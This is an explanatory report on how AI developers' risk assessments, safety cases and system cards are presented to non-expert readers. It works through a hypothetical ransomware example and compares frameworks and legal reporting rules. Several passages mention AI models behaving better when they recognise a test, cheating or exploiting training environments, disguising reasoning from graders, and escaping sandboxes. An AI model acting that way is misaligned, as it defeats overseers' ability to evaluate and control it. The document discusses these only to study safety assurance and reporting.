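# Reporting AI risk assessments and safety cases to non-experts

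## Risk assessments, safety cases and the people who read them

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, test whether their models could cause serious harm or help someone else cause it, and they publish some of the results. Regulators, legislators and firms deciding whether to buy a model have reason to read these results. Some of the people with the most at stake never use the model. For example, a small business owner may face more capable criminals after its release. Most people in these groups are non-expert readers, meaning anyone who must act on a risk result or judge it without training in AI evaluation or safety engineering.

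Readers get the results of risk assessments through several kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. A system card, which some developers call a model card, comes out with a model and describes that model's tests, test results, limits and safeguards. A risk report covers the overall risk from a developer's models. Companies that have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also send the EU AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report (Model Report). Each developer writes these documents with its own scales, terms and structure. A common reporting format would replace these with a fixed set of fields, scales and presentation rules. It might include a lay summary, a short account of a technical document for readers without specialist training.

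### How a risk assessment reaches a number

In a risk assessment, assessors identify possible harms, estimate how likely and severe they are, and judge whether they are acceptable. The result for each harm is a risk estimate, which can be a number, a range, a category or a description in words.

In a hypothetical region with 100,000 small firms, 100 suffer a loss in an ordinary year from ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A developer wants to release a new AI model that writes code well, including code that breaks into networks. How many firms will suffer such a loss in a year once the model is out?

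The developer starts from the baseline of 100, which it can take from police and insurance records, and adds the losses caused by the model. Attack simulations show how much the model helps a criminal, safeguard tests show how often refusals and account monitoring stop such requests, and experts estimate how many criminals will try. Suppose these results imply 600 extra attacks a year that get past the safeguards, and one in twenty causes a loss. That makes 30 extra losses and an estimate of 130. This is an estimate of the residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, because the 600 attacks exclude those the safeguards stop.

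All of these inputs are uncertain, and the number of criminals is the most uncertain. The developer therefore gives a 90% interval of 105 to 180, meaning it puts a 90% probability on the true figure lying in that range.

The next step is to compare the estimate with a risk threshold, the level of risk or capability at which a developer or regulator requires a stated action. This developer has set its threshold at 150 losses a year, above which it will not release the model without stronger safeguards. The model passes if the rule applies to the central estimate of 130, but fails by 30 firms if it applies to the upper end of the interval. Assuming that 130 is the median and that the interval leaves 5% on each side, a reader with only these figures can place the chance of more than 150 losses between 5% and 50%, but no more precisely.

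Another problem is that the threshold counts all ransomware losses, whoever caused them. If ordinary ransomware caused 125 losses in a year instead of the usual 100, the total would rise to 155 even if the model had not changed.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches another kind of threshold, for catastrophes, under which a risk is unacceptable if the model has a probability of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. It also describes the practice, common in other industries, of dividing risk into three regions. Risk in the top region is unacceptable, risk in the bottom region needs no further work, and the operator must take every reasonable measure to reduce risk in the middle region. If the ransomware developer used this approach with a ceiling of 150 and a floor of, say, 110, it would have to show at an estimate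 of 130 that it had done all it reasonably could.

The safety frameworks that existed when Buhl and colleagues wrote relied on capability thresholds, such as whether a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. These thresholds are proxies for risk, because they describe what a model can do but not how many firms would be harmed as a result. Buhl and colleagues think safety cases should move towards direct measures of risk as methods improve.

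### How a safety case gets from the number to a decision

An estimate below a threshold is meaningful only if the tests measured the right thing, 600 attacks is a fair guess, and 150 is a sensible limit. Somebody has to justify these assumptions in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: scope, objective, arguments and evidence. The scope gives the conditions under which the argument holds. Here, the model runs on the developer's own online service, with its safeguards on, for one year. The objective defines "safe enough", here as no more than 150 losses. The arguments explain why the evidence is good enough reason to think the developer has met the objective. The evidence consists of test results, records and expert judgements. The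 system counts as unsafe until the argument is convincing. A safety case has to be about the outcome, so it isn't enough to claim that the developer ran the best available tests. If the case relies on the developer having followed its own safety framework, it must also explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable.

The developer writes the case, and a reviewer, preferably an independent one, looks for flaws in it. A decision-maker, such as the company's board or a regulator, then gives or withholds approval.

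Developers can choose among several lines of argument. Buhl and colleagues list four, which they take from earlier work by Clymer and colleagues:

- inability: the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm
- control: safeguards prevent it from doing so
- trustworthiness: the model reliably does not cause harm, though it could
- deference: other AI systems have verified that it will not

The ransomware case relies on a control argument, because the figure of 600 depends on how well the safeguards hold. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to argue from inability, and thought such arguments would stop working as models improved. They knew of no well-established methods for supporting the other three kinds of argument.

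Safety cases have long been used, but it is less clear how well they work in general. *Safety cases for frontier AI* cites critics who say that safety cases give a false sense of assurance, and acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence that they are effective. It adds that practitioners mostly believe they are, but practitioners' belief in their own method is weak evidence for it.

Safety cases have been used for six decades in sectors such as nuclear power, defence and automotive, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). Work on safety cases for frontier AI began in 2024. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which criticises how AI developers and researchers have adopted the method, cites the papers by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues as examples of the initial research. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety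 Institute until February 2025, built on the paper by Clymer and colleagues. It announced that it would sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any then in existence, focusing on loss of control and autonomy. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues then published a template for cyberattack capabilities, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). AISI's own list, *Safety Cases*, continues to June 2025 with sketches on AI control, alignment through debate and safeguards against misuse.

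The institute thought safety cases would be used mostly by people inside the companies, according to Buhl, Hilton and colleagues in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*. A developer might use a case to check an upcoming model against its safety framework, and send the case to outsiders to challenge. An incident team might check whether the case already covers a newly posted method of getting round the safeguards. The institute's staff could "imagine" cases being published later. They also said that nobody could yet write a full and correct safety case for frontier AI. The open problems they listed included how to word the top claim, how to quantify confidence and which notation suits frontier AI best.

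### The example as claims, arguments and evidence

The plainest notation is Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE), which the safety consultancy Adelard developed. In Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a claim is a statement that someone can assess as true or false. An argument describes the approach that connects a claim to its support, and the writer may leave it out where the connection is obvious. Evidence is a reference to the report or record that backs the claim. The hypothetical ransomware case comes out like this:

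- Claim: with its safeguards on, the model is acceptably safe for the region's small firms as regards ransomware, where "acceptably safe" means no more than 150 losses a year.
  - Argument: add the losses that the model causes to those that happen without it, compare the total with 150, and allow for uncertainty.
    - Claim: without the model, 100 firms a year suffer a loss.
      - Evidence: police and insurance records.
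    - Claim: the model adds about 30 losses a year (90% interval 5 to 80).
      - Evidence: attack simulations, safeguard tests, expert estimates of criminal use.
    - Claim: the chance of more than 150 losses is low enough to accept.
      - Evidence: none so far.

The last line shows why the layout is useful. In a page of prose, a writer could go from "130" to "below our threshold" without anyone noticing that a claim about the upper end of the interval had no support.

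### The same example in Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) represents the argument as a diagram. It was developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association of safety engineers, publishes the current definition, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes the claim tree, which closely resembles the list above, as a simplified version of GSN.

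| Element | Symbol | In the hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal G1 | Rectangle | The model is acceptably safe for the region's small firms as regards ransomware |
| Context C1 | Rounded rectangle | Developer's online service, safeguards on, 100,000 firms, one year; "acceptably safe" means no more than 150 losses |
| Justification J1 | Oval with a J | 150 is the limit in the developer's safety framework |
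| Strategy S1 | Parallelogram | Argument by adding the model's losses to existing losses and allowing for uncertainty |
| Assumption A1 | Oval with an A | Criminals will try to use the model as often as the experts expect |
| Goal G2 | Rectangle | Without the model, 100 firms a year suffer a loss |
| Solution Sn1 | Circle | Police and insurance records |
| Goal G3 | Rectangle | The model adds about 30 losses a year |
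| Solutions Sn2, Sn3, Sn4 | Circles | Attack simulations; safeguard tests; expert estimates |
| Goal G4, undeveloped | Rectangle with a hollow diamond | The chance of more than 150 losses is acceptably low |

Goals are the claims, and each must be a single full statement. A strategy explains how the lower goals together support the higher one, and is roughly what CAE calls an argument. In GSN, "argument" usually means the whole structure, which can confuse people comparing documents. Solutions contain no claims and only point to evidence. Arrows with solid heads mean "supported by" and run from G1 through S1 to the lower goals and on to the solutions. Arrows with hollow heads mean "in the context of" and attach C1 and J1 to the top goal and A1 to the strategy. The diagram must not contain loops, so no goal can support itself.

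The ovals at the edge of the diagram deserve close attention because they contain statements with no support beneath them. An assumption is a statement that the writer has deliberately left unsupported, and it applies to everything below the point where it attaches. If criminals try twice as often as assumed in A1, the number of attacks rises from 600 to 1,200, the model adds 60 losses, and the total of 160 exceeds the threshold. A justification gives a reason but also has nothing beneath it. J1 gives the source of the number 150 but doesn't explain why 150 losses would be tolerable. Buhl and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, want a safety case to defend its thresholds, and a better diagram would turn J1 into a goal supported by evidence. The hollow diamond on G4 marks a line of argument that the writer has not developed.

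SCSC acknowledges that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true, and that readers must decide for themselves whether the top goal has enough support. Its intended readers are system developers, engineers, independent assessors and certification authorities, who are all specialists.

### What a standard can fix

A standard for safety reporting can set separate rules for notation, content and presentation. Notation is the set of symbols and links used to display an argument. Content is what the report must include, which covers the harms, the units they are measured in, the baseline, the interval and the threshold. Presentation is how the result is shown to the reader, including its position on the page, its wording, and the choice between "130 in 100,000", "0.13%" and "30% more than before" to describe the same estimate.

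Three standards bear on safety cases directly, and it is easy to assume that between them they have the matter covered.

| Standard | Notation | Content of the report | Presentation to readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCSC, GSN Community Standard | Settled: symbols, links, grammar | Open | Diagram layout only, as guidance |
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 | Open by design | Terms and fields settled; harms, units and thresholds open | Open |
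| Structured Assurance Case Metamodel | Settled for software, with a graphical notation | Open | Open |

*Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, 2022) comes closest to prescribing content. It covers assurance cases, which include safety cases, and gives each case a main field for the claim and its argument, an evidence field, and a report field for an introduction. Every item of evidence must come with its scope, uncertainty and assumptions. This would help in the ransomware case, because the developer could not cite its safeguard tests without indicating how far to trust them. But the standard places no requirements on the quality of the contents, allows values and uncertainties to be non-numerical, and lets the contents of the report field vary between cases. A developer following it is even expected to write different cases about one system for different audiences.

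The third standard, the *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026), or SACM, is a data format from the Object Management Group (OMG), a standards consortium. Version 2.3, from October 2023, is the formal version, and 2.4 has been in beta since September 2026. The University of York's *Isabelle/SACM* describes SACM as a way to express machine-readable assurance cases that unifies GSN and CAE. The standard serves people who build software tools, since under its conformance clauses software conforms if it can import and export files with the right structure.

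So one developer could report "130 losses per 100,000 firms, 90% interval 105 to 180" and another "moderate cyber risk, within our limits". Both reports could meet all three standards, but a reader could not compare them.

### Readers, decisions and a test

What a reader needs from a report depends on the decision in front of them.

| Reader | Decision | What the decision turns on in the example |
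|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Accept the case, ask for more evidence or restrict the release | How likely the total is to exceed 150, and who chose 150 |
| Legislator | Whether the law should set thresholds or require different reports | Whether 30 extra losses a year are tolerable, and who bears them |
| Business customer | Whether to buy the model, and with what protections | Whether the planned use falls inside the scope of the safety case |
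| User | Whether to use the model for a given task, and how | The model's limits and what its safeguards block |
| Member of the public | Whether to take precautions, and whether to support or oppose the release | A small firm's yearly risk rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1.3 in 1,000 |

People who write about AI transparency often ask for reports to be "interpretable". The word is useful only if someone can check whether it applies, so here it means that the reader can find the result, restate it correctly and use it. In the ransomware example, the reader should be able to find the estimate, its interval and the threshold without help. A correct restatement would be something like "about 130 firms in 100,000 will probably suffer a loss each year, up from 100, though it could be as few as 105 or as many as 180". "130 extra firms" would be incorrect, and so would "the developer proved that losses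 will stay under 150". The reader should then be able to use the result to make the decision in the table. The regulator asks about the upper end of the interval, and the shop owner works out whether better backups are worth the money.

This test only checks whether the reader understands the estimate, so a report can pass it and still be wrong. A report can also pass with one reader and fail with another. A safety engineer would follow the GSN version of the ransomware case fairly easily. The shop owner would probably fail at the first step, because the figure of 130 isn't in any of the boxes and the reader has to add it up.

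## What AI developers publish about risk

The three steps from the ransomware example (find the result, restate it correctly, use it) also apply to real documents. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all published safety frameworks, and Anthropic and OpenAI also often publish reports on particular models. A patient reader can find most of the conclusions, but restating them correctly is harder, and using them to compare one company's model with another's is nearly impossible.

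### Anthropic's system cards and risk reports

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes both system cards and risk reports. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, the company uses each card either to update the overall assessment in its latest risk report or to state that the new model doesn't change it.

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under version 3 of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It covers Anthropic's models, including those that only its staff use, and weighs their capabilities against security controls and other safeguards. For each of four kinds of catastrophe, Anthropic assesses how much risk its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. It also assesses how much risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had similar models and practices. Legislators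 need both assessments, because a company can truthfully report a small added risk when its competitors' models are just as dangerous.

These documents are long. The table of contents of the Opus 5 card runs to page 193, and that of the February risk report to page 102. Each has an executive summary near the front. The risk report's summary is mostly a three-page table, with the overall verdicts in the bottom row, on page 10. One entry in the contents reads "Appendix redacted" and doesn't name the appendix's subject. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August discusses changes to the redaction rules. Its argument about misaligned models starts on page 17 and continues past page 80.

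Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews most of the company's system cards in his newsletter, says he thinks this is too slow because new models arrive about every two months. Between reports, Anthropic's system cards describe only what has changed, so someone who wants the full case for the newest model has to combine the last risk report with every later card.

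The nearest thing to a lay summary is the launch announcement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) has a short safety paragraph near the top, which reports that the model got the best scores so far on an automated test of behaviour and oversteps its boundaries less often than recent models. Apart from a remark that the testing "still has limits", everything in the paragraph is favourable. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model is more mixed. For example, when Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 on carrying out tasks on a computer, without the extra safeguards that the company adds in its products, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

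### What "low" means

Anthropic gives its overall verdicts in words. The wording of its verdict on misalignment, which means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, changed several times during 2026. The clearest change is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and thezvi quotes an earlier one in *Claude Opus 4.8*.

| Document | Verdict on misalignment |
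|---|---|
| Risk report, February 2026 (on sabotage by AI models) | "Very low but not negligible" |
| System card, Claude Opus 4.8 | "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview" |
| System card, Claude Opus 5, 24 July | "very low" |
| System card, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 1 September | "low rather than very low" |
| System card, Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September | "low" |

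Anthropic attributes the change in its rating from "very low" in July to "low" in September to greater uncertainty, after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. A reader who sees only the two labels will probably conclude that the newer models are more dangerous. When one word covers both the estimate and its uncertainty, a reader can't tell which changed. In the ransomware example, an interval could show greater uncertainty by widening while the estimate stayed at 130. In February Anthropic did state the two separately for one risk, novel chemical and biological weapons, which it rated "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

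Anthropic assessed the risk from Opus 4.8 as higher than for earlier models but still labelled it "very low", so a briefing that quoted only the label would have left out the increase.

The summary table in the February report gives no probabilities for these words. In a later footnote, Anthropic gives a proportional rise of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of a "very large increase" in risk. Without the starting likelihood, that could mean a rise from 10% to 15%, or from two in a million to three in a million.

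Verbal ratings of likelihood are also hard to combine. Claim 3 of the eight in Anthropic's misalignment argument in the August report is that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four lines of evidence, which it takes to suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "unlikely" respectively. Four weak reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but they add up to much less if the same blind spot affects them all, for instance because the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Anthropic lists that possibility among the limitations of its argument, but nobody can check the step from the four ratings to "very unlikely" by arithmetic.

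### Ranking the models on biological and cyber risk

For specific dangers, developers mostly report whether a model has reached a capability threshold. The thresholds are similar in outline. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical levels for three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. Google DeepMind's framework uses Critical Capability Levels, with alert thresholds as an earlier warning. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes Google DeepMind's rule that internal governance bodies review the response plan once a model reaches an alert threshold. Meta's first *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) rated models as moderate, high or critical risk.

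| Developer | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (chemical and biological) | CB-1: significant help for people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons with catastrophic potential | CB-2: can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons |
| OpenAI | High: could amplify existing routes to severe harm | Critical: could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm |
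| Google DeepMind (2025) | Alert threshold: prompts a review of the response plan | Critical Capability Level: heightened risk of severe harm if nothing is done |
| Meta (2025) | High: significant help towards a catastrophic outcome; no release | Critical: the model would uniquely enable such an outcome; development stops |

"Critical" appears in three of the four rows and means something different in each. At Meta in 2025 it meant that work on the model would stop, while at OpenAI it means that safeguards must be in place during development as well as at release.

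For biological risk, Anthropic treats Opus 5.5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. The CB-1 label is easy to misread because it is a precaution. Anthropic writes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold, and that it treats its models "conservatively" as if they do. The negative CB-2 result is a judgement that the models fall short, though Anthropic says it holds this judgement with some uncertainty for Mythos 5.1. The September summaries also describe CB-1 more narrowly, as synthesising a known weapon, while the full definition covers helping people to create or obtain a weapon and to deploy it.

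CB-1 corresponds only loosely, at best, to OpenAI's High, and CB-2 to its Critical. CB-2 describes what a well-resourced team could do without recruiting a world-leading specialist. Critical describes a new route to harm without specifying who takes it, so a model could reach one threshold without reaching the other.

Cyber risk is harder to compare because ranking models by capability doesn't settle which poses more risk. A reader can rank Anthropic's models by cyber capability from three of its executive summaries. Opus 5 falls short of Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 matches or exceeds Mythos 5, and Opus 5.5 matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its card. But Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives it only to vetted customers, while Opus 5.5 is on general sale with tighter safeguards.

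OpenAI reports cyber results as a level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company decided in August that its Astra model might have Critical capabilities. OpenAI confirmed the level for GPT-6 Astra in a September post titled *Path to Astra*. The same month, Anthropic wrote that it saw "no indication" that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities. Astra may be the more dangerous model, but the two statements don't establish this, because they address different questions and rest on different tests. thezvi notes that version 3 of Anthropic's framework dropped its threshold for cyber operations, though cyber remains a core test at OpenAI and Google. Google DeepMind and Meta each have their own definitions too, and none of the four sets can be converted into another.

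Newer models have not changed this. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates their release to 9 November, and OpenAI's *Safety* page lists GPT-6 Cyber under 5 November. OpenAI's scale may soon change, since The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company is rewriting the framework.

OpenAI has since proposed basing shared capability limits on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts the next part of a text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify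 them. Even a perfect version of the measure would cover only capability, so it wouldn't help a non-expert such as a shop owner.

### Outside reviewers and a threshold of two

Readers who can't judge a result themselves might rely on an independent evaluator. For Anthropic's results, that is often METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. In its September cards, Anthropic describes outside testing as "consistent" with its own conclusions on AI research and development, and names METR as the tester of Mythos 5.1.

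METR helps assess how much Claude speeds up Anthropic's own research. One of the company's thresholds is a doubling of the rate of progress. Anthropic reported in September that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling due to AI. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up R&D inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. That estimate was for an internal model more advanced than the one on sale. A few days later Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and stated in its card that internal use of the model does not double the company's overall rate of progress.

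Mowshowitz thinks that statement is too confident. He cites a central estimate of 1.88, with a 95% interval of 1.62 to 2.28, and notes that 32 of 100 repeated fits of the data gave 2 or more. The ransomware developer had the same difficulty with its limit of 150 losses. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about biology and cyber risk. He wants Anthropic to say in advance which result would change its mind, a request that seems fair and easy to meet.

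He reports that, the day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before it sells shares to the public, to say that it had met the R&D threshold after all. The rule applies when the company will "observe or expect" the acceleration, and Anthropic now expected it from future models. The card and the filing can both be accurate, but a business customer who read only the card would have wrongly concluded that Anthropic had not met the threshold.

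METR's review has limits too. METR thought Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate Anthropic's research, but said it was uncertain. Some of the evidence it listed came from Anthropic, such as the model's results on an internal set of month-long research tasks. Mowshowitz has the impression that METR can run only a few tests of its own. The RSP, as he quotes it, requires external review of risk reports only "in certain circumstances". The August report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, which is not independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

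### Safety cases for training runs

In September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (RL). In RL a model attempts tasks and developers reward the attempts that score well. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

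The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many of the particulars:

- remove training tasks that reward a model for cheating, and penalise attempts to exploit the test environment
- track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which training stops
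- keep automated graders from seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it
- attack the sandbox (the sealed environment in which the model trains) with partly trained versions of the model, to find gaps
- store records of the model's activity where nobody can alter them
- monitor the run live, with alerts that pause it automatically

These precautions are sensible, but a list of precautions isn't yet a safety case. Buhl and colleagues want the top claim to be about the outcome, so a developer would still have to explain why following the list makes the chance of an escape acceptably small. For example, according to Help Net Security, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, and its staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. A reviewer can check both times,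 but a risk estimate would need a separate argument about how much harm a capable model could do in that hour.

The guidelines also leave out deployment, both inside the company and to customers, which is the stage most outside readers have to make decisions about. OpenAI went further in November with *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which says that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to release. The post describes this process but doesn't include a safety case for a named model, with its claims and evidence.

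No developer appears to have published a complete safety case. Anthropic's August risk report comes closest, and it improves on Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, which grouped its argument under four broader claims. The August report defines its scope by naming the models and uses it covers, gives evidence for its claims and sub-claims, and lists ways its argument could fail. One claim is that Anthropic has considered enough of the possible threats, which many safety cases would leave as an assumption. The report's weak part is its objective, because it concludes that risk is "low" but its claims don't include a limit above which a risk would be too high. Readers also can't inspect the evidence that Anthropic withholds.

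Anthropic's current RSP replaces fixed safety levels with a requirement to make a strong argument. Mowshowitz objects more bluntly that a company that judges its own argument can always find it convincing. Anthropic could answer that fixed levels written years ahead would be arbitrary. He has some sympathy with that, but thinks a company should be able to name at least some results that would stop it. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI now wants international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Reviewers could use such definitions to judge an argument, whoever wrote it.

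### What the AI Safety Index measures

An outside body can try to compare developers when their own documents don't allow it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compares nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts graded each company from A to F in each domain, using absolute standards and choosing their own weights. The published grades are averages, with a C counted as 2.0 and a B as 3.0.

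| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all do better than the other five companies, three of which fail. Meta's grade is up from a D in the winter 2025 edition, and OpenAI's is down from a C+. The reviewers asked Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and asked the other three to make their thresholds measurable. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. They credited Meta with more detail on how it identifies risks, but asked it to set up a way to audit its framework.

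A letter grade easily passes the restatement test, and the institute says it designed the index for general audiences as well as specialists. But the grades rank companies by their practices, so a customer choosing a model could wrongly assume that a higher grade means a less harmful model. A careless company with a weak model might cause less harm than a careful one with a very capable model.

The "Information sharing" category also covers more than its name suggests. Two of its ten indicators are whether the company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. Others cover support for voluntary commitments and positions on regulation. None of the 37 indicators measures whether an outsider can understand what a company publishes, so Anthropic's B+ is not evidence that a legislator could follow the Opus 5.5 card.

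### Risks that the documents leave out

A reader may also look for a risk that the document doesn't cover. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a harm counts as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The 30 extra ransomware losses in the example fall far below that, so the risk the shop owner needs to know about would not qualify for tracking. OpenAI says it deals with many lesser harms in other ways. Anthropic's February report likewise covers only a few catastrophic risks and leaves others to the company's usage policy and research. thezvi notes that Anthropic's current RSP has no radiological or nuclear thresholds. OpenAI includes those dangers among the research topics for which it has yet to develop mature tests.

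In *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Future of Being Human), Andrew Maynard, who studies risk and innovation, compares the safety and compliance documents that the four developers published between 2023 and 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced an earlier version of the paper under his direction as an experiment, and he then spent three days rewriting it.

Maynard's main example is persuasion. In December 2023, OpenAI's first framework treated it as one of four tracked risks, with its own scale from low to critical. OpenAI removed it in April 2025. Under the new criteria, a tracked risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Maynard accepts that these measures are real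 but objects that they are discretionary, with no published thresholds and no dated record that outsiders can hold the company to.

The risk returned under another name in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU. According to Maynard, the framework covers "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference, though OpenAI describes its work on the subject as exploratory. He sees little sign that the danger had suddenly grown in the intervening year, and concludes that regulators had begun to influence which risks OpenAI lists. Google DeepMind is a partial exception to the pattern. The Future of Life Institute reports that the company added manipulation to its own safety framework.

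Maynard identifies four filters that determine which risks a company keeps in its own framework: whether it can measure the risk, how severe the harm is, whether anyone can audit the response, and how much acting on the risk would disadvantage it against competitors. OpenAI openly states the first two as criteria. There is a case for them, since a company could not meaningfully commit to a threshold for something nobody can measure. But a harm can then drop out of the public record because the tests for it are poor, and a reader who sees no entry for manipulation cannot tell whether the risk is small or unmeasured.

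## What the law requires to be reported, to whom and in what form

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework responds to laws in California and the EU. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's regulator receives much more information about a model's risks than the public does, whereas California receives little about a released model beyond what the public can read. The reporting rules in all four places leave the scale and wording of a risk estimate almost entirely to the developer.

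### The Model Report

The EU AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, which roughly means large-scale harm from the most capable models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a company can meet those duties. Companies don't have to sign the Code, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. They may show compliance by other appropriate methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the European Commission's enforcement begins.

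A signatory must write a Model Report before it puts a model on the market. For a reader who wants to know about risk, the most important contents are:

- a detailed justification for why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margin
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- an estimate of the probability and severity of each systemic risk
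- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's full capabilities drawn out
- all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test
- any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows

This covers most of what Buhl and colleagues expect in a safety case. The second item would be particularly useful in the ransomware example, because the developer would have to disclose that its justification fails if criminals try twice as often as the experts expect. Readers of the GSN diagram had to work that out themselves.

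The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, must get the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The company normally provides the report by the time the model goes on the market. The company can take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith and it first sends an interim report that contains the justification. For its most capable models, the company sends an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed or a more capable one is less than a month away. Each update comes with a log of what changed and why, so a reader wouldn't have to combine one long report with every later system card.

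The AI Office also gets the company's full safety framework. EU confidentiality rules protect what companies send, so a legislator or customer can't expect to read the same documents.

### Any "adequate" format

The Code requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. They can express the estimate as a risk score, a risk matrix (a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other), a probability distribution or "in other adequate formats". The estimate can be in numbers, words or a mixture, and the Code's examples include the single word "moderate".

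Suppose the ransomware developer had to report its result under this rule. Its model adds about 30 losses a year, with a 90% interval of 5 to 80. The limit of 150 total losses allows 50 extra ones, which would cause €10 million of extra damage if the average loss is €200,000.

| Form of estimate | How the ransomware result might look | Can a reader check it against the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Score in words | "Moderate" | No |
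| Matrix in words | "Probability: likely" × "impact: low" | No |
| Matrix in numbers | "90%" × "€1 million to €16 million damage" | Only roughly, because the limit lies inside the range |
| Probability distribution | A curve of possible extra losses, with its median at 30 | Yes, by reading off the chance of more than 50 |

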